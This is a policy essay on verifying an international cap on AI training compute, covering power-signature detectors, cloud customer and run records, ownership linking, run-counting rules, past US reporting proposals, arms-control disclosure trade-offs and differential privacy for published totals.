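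*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is the closest test of the method that Baker and colleagues describe. Kimpson trained a detector only on the declared work, inference and idling, so that it would flag anything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with inference, typically within three seconds. In 8.8 hours of declared work only, it raised one false alarm. A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain, but if it held and every chip in the fictional fleet had such a monitor, the verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should produce.

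Kimpson's detector also depends on the operator being honest at the start, because the verifier has to record the declared work on the operator's own chips. When he mixed a little training into those recordings, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work.

In practice, a verifier may only have access to the power meter for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated what such a meter would record. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their combined power rises and falls in step. In five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. The most effective disguise escaped detection in 73% of recordings,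 but over a full day the method still caught 87% of the runs that used it. In a small-scale trial, the disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model. This makes compute accounting easier, because a disguised run leaves more chip-hours unaccounted for.

These figures come from simulated power readings, and other regular loads can look like training. A per-run cap is also hard to check this way because the fictional state did fifteen legal training runs in the quarter. An alarm that indicates training is informative at a site that has declared only inference, but it shows very little at a site that has declared training. Kimpson and colleagues note that their method can't establish how large a run is, so the verifier would still have to measure total energy.

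Work on network data is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a device to capture all traffic in and out of a data center with 100,000 or more AI chips. A verifier can then replay the recorded inputs elsewhere and check whether the outputs match. The paper does not test how well traffic reveals training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how the network could instead be used to prevent training. Groups of, say, 128 chips could have fast internal connections but a very slow outside connection, which could carry users' text but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run.

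The chips could also count their own operations, which would remove the need to estimate utilization. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. These processors could combine their records into a verified claim that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but they are meant for debugging, and software can access them.

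### Why a declared sum is not enough

All of these outside checks depend on what the chips were supposed to be doing. Suppose that training in the fictional state ran at 50% utilization and everything else at 30%, and that the state declares only its total of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the verifier assumes it was all training, the total accounts for 173 million chip-hours, leaving 43 million unexplained. If the verifier assumes it was all inference, the total would require 288 million chip-hours, more than the fleet has. If the state instead declares 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP of training and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of other work, these account for 106 million and 111 million chip-hours, which together match the fleet's capacity for the quarter to within rounding.

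Totals by use would be enough for that calculation, but they wouldn't show that the computing was used as declared. The formulas of Baker and colleagues start from declared operations that the verifier has already confirmed, for instance by re-running samples of the work. The verifier can re-run part of a training run if it has the code and data, but it can't do this with only a national total.

A total alone is equally unhelpful for the other two methods. If the number format is unknown, the energy an A100 uses per operation could fall anywhere within a 25-fold range. A signature check has nothing to match against unless its reference recordings cover every permitted workload. When Kimpson left idling out of his detector's reference recordings, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

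The verifier therefore can't fully check a state's declared total using aggregate data alone, and needs some way to test the workloads behind it. It doesn't need to know whose workloads they were, because none of the three methods uses customers' names. Records under pseudonyms would be enough if they also identified the work.

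## What customer and run records add

A verifier can test declared workloads without knowing whose they were, but customer names help when the figures don't add up or when one company is behind several entries that look unrelated. If the verifier finds 43 million chip-hours that no declared use explains, it can use the records to see which provider the hours came from, which customers had chips there and whom to question.

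### Claims an inspector can test

The largest declared run in the fictional state used 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Its run record might name a developer, Juniper (invented), and list 25,700 chips in two data centers for the 90 days from January 1. An inspector can check nearly all of this. The inspector can look for the chips in those buildings by serial number. The allocation logs should assign them to Juniper from January 1, and metered power use should be consistent with training from the same day. If Juniper saved copies of the unfinished model, the inspector can pick one from mid-February and ask for a short stretch of the training to be repeated. An engineer can also judge whether the 40% utilization implied by these figures is plausible.

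A false entry also has to fit the entries around it. If Juniper really trained until the end of April, the run used 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP and broke the cap. The state could shorten the dates in the record, but that would leave 25,700 chips with no recorded work for 30 days, or 18.5 million chip-hours. The state would have to leave those hours unexplained or invent a customer for them, and the inspector could ask to meet the customer.

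Customer names also allow a narrower response to a violation. Cloud providers can already suspend a single account, so the response need not be a demand to pause a whole data center.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose tracing chips and their users through a global chip registry and identity checks on buyers, so that use above an agreed limit becomes visible. They treat this tracing as one of three supports for a pause on large training runs, along with legal controls and limits built into the chips, and they expect the system to collapse if any of the three is missing.

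### Two records of the same rental

A rental usually leaves two records, the provider's bill and the customer's account of what it bought. A verifier who has both can compare them. If a provider billed 21.6 million chip-hours and the customer's run records cover only 14.4 million, the other 7.2 million could have been idle time or up to 0.10 × 10^26 FLOP of undeclared work. Comparing the records also makes it harder to invent a customer, because the invented company would need its own accounts and payments.

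In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose a similar comparison for hardware. They list methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls, and suggest that the same methods could help monitor future international agreements. To trace a sample of chips, an auditor would compare the export license application with the carrier's tracking data, the shipping documents and the warehouse's receiving log. These records come from different companies, so a lie would have to be consistent across them. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

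A physical check might have missed one alleged smuggling scheme. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers took the place of servers that had already left for China. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list could have found nothing wrong.

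Matching is most useful when the provider and the customer have different interests, and in AI they often don't. Google trains its own models in its own data centers, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that they host. Under a treaty, a government that wants to cheat could also order both to report the same false figure. A match would be stronger evidence if the two were in different treaty states, because cheating would then require both governments to cooperate.

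### The compute provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for collecting customer records, which they call a compute provisioning audit. Provisioning here means making chips available to a customer. They imagine that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, lets a foreign cloud provider buy American chips on the condition that it supplies no more than a certain number of FLOP to non-US customers. To show that it has kept to the condition, the provider would take four steps:

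1. It compiles its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period and links them to a unique identifier for each customer. Where it has measurements of utilization or power, it adds them.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP from chips, peak speed, utilization and time, as for a training run. If it can't measure utilization, it applies a default figure to the billed chip-hours or makes an estimate from power.
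3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the total chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports the total for each customer to BIS or to accredited auditors, with the billing and utilization records behind it.

The third step catches a provider that drops a job from a customer's report but still bills for it. Suppose a provider in the fictional state billed 60 million chip-hours, but the jobs in its report add up to 52 million. The missing 8 million chip-hours amount to 0.12 × 10^26 FLOP, and the provider has to explain them. This check can't catch a job that the provider never billed, because that job appears in neither the bills nor the report. To find unbilled jobs, a verifier has to start from the list of chips rather than the invoices.

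Avellar and Grunewald take the accounting from earlier research on cloud providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. That research describes two ways a provider can estimate how many operations a customer ran. The provider can work from its billing data and an assumed utilization, without looking at the customer's code or training data, or it can measure what the chips did from their operation counters, memory traffic, network traffic or power draw. Measurement is more precise but requires more access to the machines. Neither method shows which of the customer's workloads the operations belonged to, so both give only an upper limit for any single run.

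The provider's usage records are more trustworthy than its records of who the customer is, because a customer can register under a false name or through a shell company but can hardly alter the provider's count of the hours it used.

Because the audit exposes commercial records, Avellar and Grunewald would limit it to customers who exceed a threshold, such as a certain number of chip-hours in a quarter, and who are in places with a high risk of prohibited uses. A treaty could keep the threshold but probably not the limit to high-risk places, since a training cap would apply to everyone. For a related check on customers' lines of business, Avellar and Grunewald suggest reviewing the threshold periodically or tying it to the amount of computing produced each year, so that the check doesn't gradually cover too many customers.

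They also think the audit would need a platform for providers to share information, because a customer could split its work among several providers. They model this on the financial sector, where institutions share indicators of fraud that no single institution could recognize from its own accounts.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium, meaning it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. They call it relatively invasive, their grade for methods that need limited or remote access but no ongoing view of proprietary operational data. They also class it as novel, since nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. They based these ratings on judgment rather than tests.

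For a treaty, "medium" may be too generous. The evaders the paper considers include well-resourced entities linked to states, but the provider does the measuring, and the paper acknowledges that most of its methods depend to some degree on trusting the company that supplies the documents. Under a training cap, the provider's own government might be behind the violation.

The timetable would also need to change, because half-yearly reports can show who broke a limit but are too slow to stop the training run. If a developer breaks the limit between January and March and the provider reports in July, the model will have been finished for three months.

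### One owner behind three accounts

Names make it possible to link accounts by owner, which is their main advantage over anonymous entries. Suppose three companies, one per provider, rent chips in the fictional state in a later quarter. All the chips run at 40% utilization for 90 days.

| Customer on the bill | Chips | Chip-hours (millions) | FLOP (× 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Analytics, at provider A | 15,000 | 32.4 | 0.47 |
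| Birch Research, at provider B | 10,000 | 21.6 | 0.31 |
| Cedar Labs, at provider C | 10,000 | 21.6 | 0.31 |
| All three together | 35,000 | 75.6 | 1.09 |

Each provider sees a customer that used less than half the cap. Only someone who looks up the customers' beneficial owners finds that one holding company controls all three customers and that together they could have carried out an illegal run.

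Avellar and Grunewald describe how such a search could work for companies that buy chips. The seller collects the buyer's registration number, its parent companies and subsidiaries, its directors' names and its beneficial owners' shares. Automated services then compare these with corporate filings and sanctions lists. The services can miss a concealed owner if their data are incomplete or out of date, and Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks, too, as medium in effectiveness. They also see them as a screen before a sale, not as continuing surveillance. A training cap would need repeated checks, because a company can change hands in the middle of a run.

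Even a perfect register of owners would not show that two independent companies had agreed to train one model together. Network records could help detect this. Clusters that train a model at the same time have to keep exchanging data, and moving a run from one provider to another involves a large transfer of the unfinished model. Providers already meter the data that enter and leave their clusters.

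Providers should also record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a run can move between them. An owner could rent 33,000 chips from each of the three providers in turn, for 35 days at a time. Each provider would report 0.40 × 10^26 FLOP, while the whole run would total 1.2 × 10^26. But each would also have seen a customer computing fast enough to reach the cap in 88 days, which is a good reason to ask what the customer did before and after the rental.

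Providers have to combine accounts by owner before applying the reporting threshold, or they can lose the benefit of linking. If they apply a threshold of 25 million chip-hours to each account, only Alder Analytics will appear in the reports. Lowering the threshold to a third of the cap, about 23 million chip-hours, guarantees that at least one account in any three-way split of an illegal run will be reported. In this example, though, Alder would still be the only one, and its 0.47 × 10^26 FLOP is legal. Combining accounts first requires providers to share the identities of customers who are individually too small to report, unless they can use cryptography to find the matches in secret.

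*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for earlier warning, in which providers would count each customer's chip-hours as they accumulate and set warnings at fixed fractions of the regulatory limit, without access to the customer's data or code. The paper also notes that a customer refused by one provider can still divide its computing among others or move to another jurisdiction.

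Splitting a run across accounts gets harder as the run gets larger. A run at ten times the cap would need more than ten accounts to keep each one below the cap. If each account had to be at a different provider, the developer might struggle to find enough, because few providers rent out clusters of that size. Linking therefore matters most for runs only slightly over the cap, like the one in the table.

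### What a bill doesn't show

The 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP in the table is the most compute the owner could have put into one run. It doesn't prove that such a run took place. The three companies may have trained three unrelated models, each well below the cap, or done no training at all.

The total also depends on the default utilization. If the default were 35% instead of 40%, the owner's total would be 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP, which would appear to be within the cap. A provider that wanted to help its customers could choose the lower figure, so the treaty would have to fix the default or require measurements.

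Customer totals can still clear many customers. If an owner used less than 10^26 FLOP over the whole period that a run could have lasted, it can't have completed an illegal run by itself, so nobody needs to know what it used the computing for. For owners above that level, the verifier needs run records as well as the total. These records show whether the owner divided its computing among several models, and the verifier can compare them with the workload.

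*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes cloud providers' billing data as usable for monitoring today but lists incomplete coverage as the main limitation, because each provider's data cover only its own customers and exclude chips that a developer owns and runs itself. This is a serious gap for a training cap, since the companies with the largest training runs are also among those most able to build their own data centers. A regime based on customer records alone could therefore miss the largest developers while closely monitoring small renters.

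Such developers would have to supply run records drawn from their allocation logs. A treaty could require them to treat their own teams as customers, but no outside company would hold a second copy of the records for comparison. The verifier would have to rely on chip counts, electricity data, tests of the declared work, and perhaps employees willing to report a false entry.

### Where one run ends and the next begins

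A run record is useful only if everyone agrees on what a run is. Developers now build a model in several stages. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to good results. In distillation, they train a second, often smaller model on the first one's outputs.

Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer spends 0.7 × 10^26 on pretraining and 0.4 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning. It then uses 0.3 × 10^26 to generate training data with the finished model and 0.2 × 10^26 to train a smaller model on that data. The counting rule determines whether the developer has broken the cap. The table gives figures in units of 10^26 FLOP.

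| What counts toward the cap | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Each training stage separately | 0.7 at most | 0.2 |
| All training of one model | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| All training of one model, plus the computing behind its teacher and its data | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The developer complies under the first rule, but the larger model exceeds the cap under the second. Under the third, the smaller model exceeds it by more than the larger one does, although its own training took only 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

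A developer could evade the first rule by stopping a run just below the cap and calling what follows a new one. The third is hard to apply to models trained partly on text generated by other companies' models, because the amount of computing used to produce that text may be unknown. The second seems the most workable, but developers could still get around it through distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of data) among the ways to get around compute thresholds. It finds that the United States, the European Union and Britain had no independent technical means of checking whether developers had done so.

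This was a smaller problem when pretraining used nearly all the computing. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that since late 2024 reasoning models and synthetic data have made post-training increasingly critical and resource-intensive. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate training from inference, because the model has to generate many attempts to learn from. Goemans and colleagues also discuss continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge throughout its life. Most current language models don't work this way, but if later ones did, a run might have no end date to record.

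With a separate limit for post-training, like the one in the draft treaty clause *Article IV*, the parties don't have to add up compute across training stages, but they must still decide when further training amounts to a new model. Run records could make disputes over this easier to settle if each entry identified the model the run started from and any model that generated its data. A verifier could then trace the sequence of models backward and apply whichever counting rule the treaty had adopted.

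Customer totals largely avoid the difficulty, since dividing a run into stages doesn't change its owner's total.

### American attempts to require reports

The United States came close to requiring both kinds of record. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect information on large training runs and computing clusters. It also called for American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any who trained a very large model.

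In January 2024 the department proposed rules that would have required the cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers, including beneficial owners, and to report large training runs by those customers. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, note that critics consider identity checks of this kind incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy.

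BIS proposed a separate rule for developers that September (Federal Register, 2024). American companies and individuals would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The rule also covered clusters with fast internal networks that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. After a notification, BIS would have sent questions about the company's training activities, the security of its model weights and the results of its safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

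Two details of the proposal matter for a treaty. BIS specified that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations; counting them as one would halve the total. It also defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power," and explicitly included fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore counts as training, but the definition leaves open whether a developer must add its compute to that of the earlier pretraining.

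The burden would have been small. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the survey, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024.

The Trump administration revoked the executive order in January 2025, and neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order still showed that a government can administer reporting based on compute. No one has tested how accurate and complete the reports would be if companies tried to evade the rules. The EU's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, also relies on figures that developers report themselves.

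American policy since then has mostly concerned where chips go. The administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 restrictions on exporting and using AI chips. It sent a draft replacement to other agencies for review in February 2026 and withdrew it without giving a reason, according to BusinessToday's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026). A later legal briefing on Mondaq reported that no replacement had followed. It advised data center operators to know which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose, because they could be liable for their tenants' violations.

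As of July 2026, the export regulations didn't directly cover access through the cloud, according to Avellar and Grunewald. BIS could already attach conditions on cloud use to an export license. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let it regulate remote access to advanced chips where national security or foreign policy was at stake. In November, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on who may rent chips, but those restrictions don't by themselves give a government a record of how much computing each customer used. As of December 2026, the United States therefore appears to have no general federal rule requiring cloud providers to report each customer's computing or developers to report each large run.

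### The case for requiring records

A national compute total that is above the per-run cap can't show whether any single run exceeded the cap, and anonymous entries can't show that three accounts belong to one owner. Someone therefore has to hold records with names and add up the compute by owner.

Customer and run records, like national totals, come from parties with a motive to lie. But a lie in a detailed record is harder to sustain because it has to agree with logs, invoices, meters and other entries. The records are weaker evidence that every run was declared, since even a hundred accurate ones don't rule out an undeclared run. They make compute accounting more precise but can't replace it or the search for undeclared chips.

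Pseudonyms could provide the same benefits with less exposure if every owner had a single pseudonym with all providers. But whoever assigns the pseudonyms has to know the names, and in most proposals that would be an authority in the state under inspection. A state that wanted to hide a large run could give its developer three pseudonyms instead of one. The verifier would need some way to test the assignment, such as choosing a few entries at random and asking to see who is behind them.

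A foreign verifier would still not need every record. In the fictional state's first quarter, all computing came to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so at most three owners can have used more than 10^26 each. If the totals by owner are accurate and no separate owners pooled their computing, no other owner can have exceeded the cap that quarter, and at most three companies have to show run records. That number grows with the number of chips. With a million chips it could be as high as 31, though only if companies just above the cap did nearly all the state's computing.

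## What each level of disclosure gives away

Even if only three companies had to show records of their training runs, their government might refuse, because a rival state could use the records for much more than checking a cap. Arms control scholars call this the transparency-security trade-off.

### Why states refuse to open up

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although doing so would save both sides money, because they don't want to let inspectors in. Inspectors who can tell whether a base holds forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, since a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

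In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. In each period the monitoring state has a probability τ of noticing an attempt to cheat, and τ rises as the monitored state opens up. An agreement is possible only if some level of τ meets two conditions:

1. Transparency: τ ≥ τ_min. Detection has to be likely enough that cheating isn't worth trying.
2. Security: τ ≤ τ_max. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

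If τ_min is greater than τ_max, no level of openness meets both conditions and there can be no agreement.

The minimum depends on the temptation to cheat. The monitored state complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the total value the agreement creates for both sides, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for complying. G is how much better off a cheat would be with the new weapon than if it were caught. One period of cheating lowers the cheat's payoff by k and produces the weapon with probability λ, and δ discounts payoffs in the next period. λ appears on the left because the model assumes everyone learns of the weapon as soon as it exists.

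Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2, in arbitrary units of value. If cheating has a 10% chance of success per period, the monitoring state needs at least a 33% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20% and nothing else changes, the monitoring state needs at least an 87% chance. A run above a training cap can finish within a quarter, so λ might be high. A state could also keep the finished model secret, and then the monitoring state would need a higher τ than the formula gives.

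The maximum a state will disclose depends on what else the monitoring state learns. As the monitoring state learns more, its prospects in a war or an arms race improve, and at some point it would do better by attacking or racing than by keeping the agreement. The monitored state can foresee this and won't disclose that much. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would then always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring.

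For a training cap, a state's level of openness is roughly how much it discloses. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a national total gives the verifier a 20% chance of noticing a violation, records under pseudonyms 60%, and named records 80%. If deterring cheating takes a 50% chance, a workable agreement requires the state to disclose at least the pseudonymous records, which it might refuse to do if its army uses the same data centers.

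Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure of Germany. Limits on the largest warships succeeded because spies could count the ships and nobody had to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman chose these two settings and the Cold War for variety, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off is decisive. But the three arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

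Espionage could do less to verify a training cap. Satellites can find large data centers, but they can't show how much of the chips' time goes to legal and illegal runs, so the verifier would need the state's cooperation.

### Dual-use chips

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to predict how hard it will be for states to cooperate on limiting it. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much that monitoring gives away.

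Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. Military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but the technology has few uses overall, so states could accept intrusive inspections that revealed little about anything else. Ships have many uses, but warships are easy to recognize, so states could check limits on them mostly from a distance. Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and also have many uses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone," and states reached agreements on almost none of the technologies in it.

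AI chips seem to belong there too. Verifying a training cap requires telling permitted computing from prohibited computing, but the same chips can do both, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software. Those chips may also serve banks, hospitals, universities and armies.

A less pessimistic 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, places large AI clusters between missile silos, which are fixed and easy to recognize, and biotechnology, where one fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A cluster of thousands of chips is an industrial installation that uses a lot of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain, but it may run commercial products alongside intelligence analysis and military programs.

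A state could disclose less by moving secret work to separate chips and asking for an exemption for them. Under the fictional state's per-run cap, the other parties might exempt 10,000 chips but not 32,000, because 32,000 could complete an entire illegal run in a quarter. Even 10,000 chips could contribute to an illegal run spread over several sites.

### What the records expose

Customer records would show which parts of a government rent chips. Large cloud providers already store classified government data, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an analysis by Heim and colleagues of how providers could help regulate AI. Bills don't contain that data, but they can still be revealing. If an intelligence agency in the fictional state normally rented 2,000 chips and then rented 9,000 in the month before a crisis, a foreign reader of the bills would learn that something was going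 on and roughly how fast the agency could expand its computing. According to War on the Rocks, a monitor could learn how fast a state can mobilize computing, what its bottlenecks are, and which facilities support national security.

Pseudonyms only partly protect customers' identities. Juniper's entry would list two data centers, and if the press has reported that Juniper rents most of both, readers could identify it without seeing its name.

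Run records are particularly useful to competitors. A year of Juniper's entries would show how long it trains, how often it restarts, and how it divides computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The entry for its next run would show the scale of an unannounced model. If rivals also learned the utilization, they would know how well Juniper's engineers use their chips. A foreign government could infer from a low figure that the country's developers get less out of their hardware than its size suggests.

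The FLOP figure also lets anyone who knows either the model's size or the amount of training data estimate the other. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so a run of 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP on a model with a trillion parameters would have used about 13 trillion tokens.

The law protects only some of this information. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects individuals' personal data and typically puts fewer limits on data about companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that oversight of frontier AI would therefore raise fewer privacy problems, since it concerns a small number of large companies. That seems right for chip-hours, but checks on beneficial owners and directors collect people's names. The companies under oversight also have some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets, which privacy law was not designed to protect.

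Contracts and laws also restrict disclosure. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, cloud providers don't look at customers' code or data without permission, except to keep their machines working or comply with the law. Even for measurements such as operation counts and network traffic, providers would need clear terms on what they collect, store and use. A bill for chip-hours would require no new intrusion, but a verifier who wanted to re-run part of the work would need the customer's consent or a legal order. For some military work, a government might have to change its own rules before giving a foreign verifier access. American arms-export regulations, for example, require companies to keep arms-related data from foreign persons.

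The harm from disclosing a record also depends on who receives it. American exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the country. Avellar and Grunewald note that the export-control bureau, the customs service and the Census Bureau can see these filings, but the government withholds them from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. Under a treaty, states could likewise keep records from the public and competitors, but they would have to give at least some of the evidence to another state or an international body.

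Domestic disclosure also has risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could hold back innovation and concentrate information and power. A government with a list of everyone who rents large numbers of chips could use it to pressure a company or a university for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

### Ranking the declarations

Baker and colleagues rank use declarations as more sensitive than ownership declarations because anyone who obtained model weights and algorithms would benefit economically, and perhaps eventually strategically. A competitor who stole a list of data centers would still have to build its own.

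An adversary could use an ownership declaration to choose military targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk, and states can also deter attacks or shield the declared sites. The risk may be greater if the declaration also lists how many chips of each type are in each building, since an attacker would then know which sites matter most.

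The ranking doesn't show where ordinary bills belong, because Baker and colleagues' use declarations contain much more than a bill does. Nobody could copy a model from a bill, but some bills could be more sensitive than a list of sites, for instance if they showed which building an intelligence agency used. The table shows what a foreign government could learn at each level of disclosure.

| Disclosure | What a foreign government could learn |
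|---|---|
| National total | How much training the country does and, over time, when it speeds up or pauses |
| Totals by site | Which data centers matter most and which are underused |
| Records under pseudonyms | The size and dates of each job, and sometimes whose it was |
| Customer records | Which companies and agencies rent chips, where and how many |
| Run records | When each developer trains and on what scale |
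| Code, training data and weights | How to reproduce the model, or the model itself |

For a company, sensitivity probably rises most between the last two rows. For a government with secret customers, the largest rise may come earlier, where customer names appear. A developer and its government could therefore disagree about which disclosures to resist.

### What outsiders can work out from a total

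A national total names nobody, but outsiders can sometimes subtract their way to a name. The fictional state declared 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP of training in its first quarter. Suppose that five developers did all of it, and that the other four have published figures that add up to 1.1 × 10^26:

1.9 × 10^26 − 1.1 × 10^26 = 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Juniper used the rest of the compute, although it has published nothing and does not appear in the declaration. Even if outsiders could estimate the other four companies' total only to within 10%, they would know that Juniper used between 0.69 × 10^26 and 0.91 × 10^26.

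A national total can reveal a developer's computing to its competitors even if no company publishes anything, because each developer knows its own share. In a country with only two large developers, either could subtract its own computing from the total to learn the other's. Companies are more exposed when a few of them do most of the training, as appears to be the case at the frontier of AI today. Breaking the total down by site or use exposes them further, because each figure then covers fewer customers.

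A series of totals also reveals timing. If the fictional state published weekly figures and the other four developers trained at a steady pace, the total would be about 14.8 × 10^24 FLOP a week while Juniper was training and 8.6 × 10^24 after it stopped. The drop would show which week the run ended. Anyone who knew the type of chip and guessed 40% utilization could also calculate that about 25,700 chips had become free. A competitor might conclude that Juniper would soon have a new model.

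War on the Rocks argues that cryptographic proofs of computing use could give away sensitive information even though they would conceal the details of training. A series of these proofs may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, even if each proof covers only an aggregate. Patterns in chip availability and outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could learn more by comparing the proofs with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific publications.

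Publishing totals less often would reveal less about timing, since a quarterly total doesn't show which week a run ended, but an illegal run would also take longer to discover.

### Separating the answer from the secret

War on the Rocks points out that software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at inferring secrets from harmless-looking compliance data. The recipient can also store the data and analyze them years later with systems that don't exist yet, so the monitored state has to consider what a more capable adversary might eventually learn from them.

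The article proposes a design requirement it calls "filterability." A monitoring system should be designed, through both technology and institutions, so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else. The inspected state should also be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed, because an inspector's promise to ignore irrelevant secrets isn't enough.

By this standard, even a national total discloses more than some checks require. Checking a total cap of 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP only requires a yes or no answer on whether the fictional state stayed below it. The exact total of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP lets outsiders work out Juniper's compute by subtraction. A verified "yes" would not allow this, and in principle a zero-knowledge proof could provide one without revealing the total.

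Some secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. If the verifier re-runs part of Juniper's training, the secret code and data are themselves the evidence, so the filter has to control what leaves the room where the check takes place. Limiting what the verifier keeps is also difficult, because a file can be copied without leaving a trace that the inspected state can find. Filterability covers only the channels that the state has agreed to, and it can't prevent an adversary from combining a narrow answer with intelligence from elsewhere. War on the Rocks concedes that nobody yet knows whether monitoring of frontier computing can meet the requirement against a determined state.

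Perfect separation may not be necessary, since parties can decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the inspections also created opportunities for spying. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, according to War on the Rocks. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

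### Adding noise to a total

Statisticians have another way to protect the people or companies behind a total. They add a random number to it before publishing, and choose the typical size of that number so that no single contributor makes much difference to the result. This is called differential privacy. It gives a guarantee that holds for every possible published figure:

probability with the customer's computing included ≤ e^ε × probability with it left out

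The same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε (epsilon) measures privacy loss, so a smaller ε means better protection. At ε = 1, including a customer can make any published figure at most 2.7 times as likely. If an outsider knew everything else and thought it equally likely that Juniper had done a capped run or nothing at all, seeing the published figure could make them at most 73% sure of either.

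A common method adds Laplace noise to the total, which is usually small but occasionally large. The noise's typical size is b = Δ ÷ ε, where Δ is the largest amount by which one customer can change the total. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/b).

Suppose the fictional state wants to hide whether any one customer did a full capped run. Then Δ is 10^26 FLOP and, with ε = 1, b is also 10^26 FLOP. The published training total would be off by more than a capped run in 37% of quarters. The true total is 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, but in 95% of quarters the published total would fall between −1.1 × 10^26 and 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes impossible negative values.

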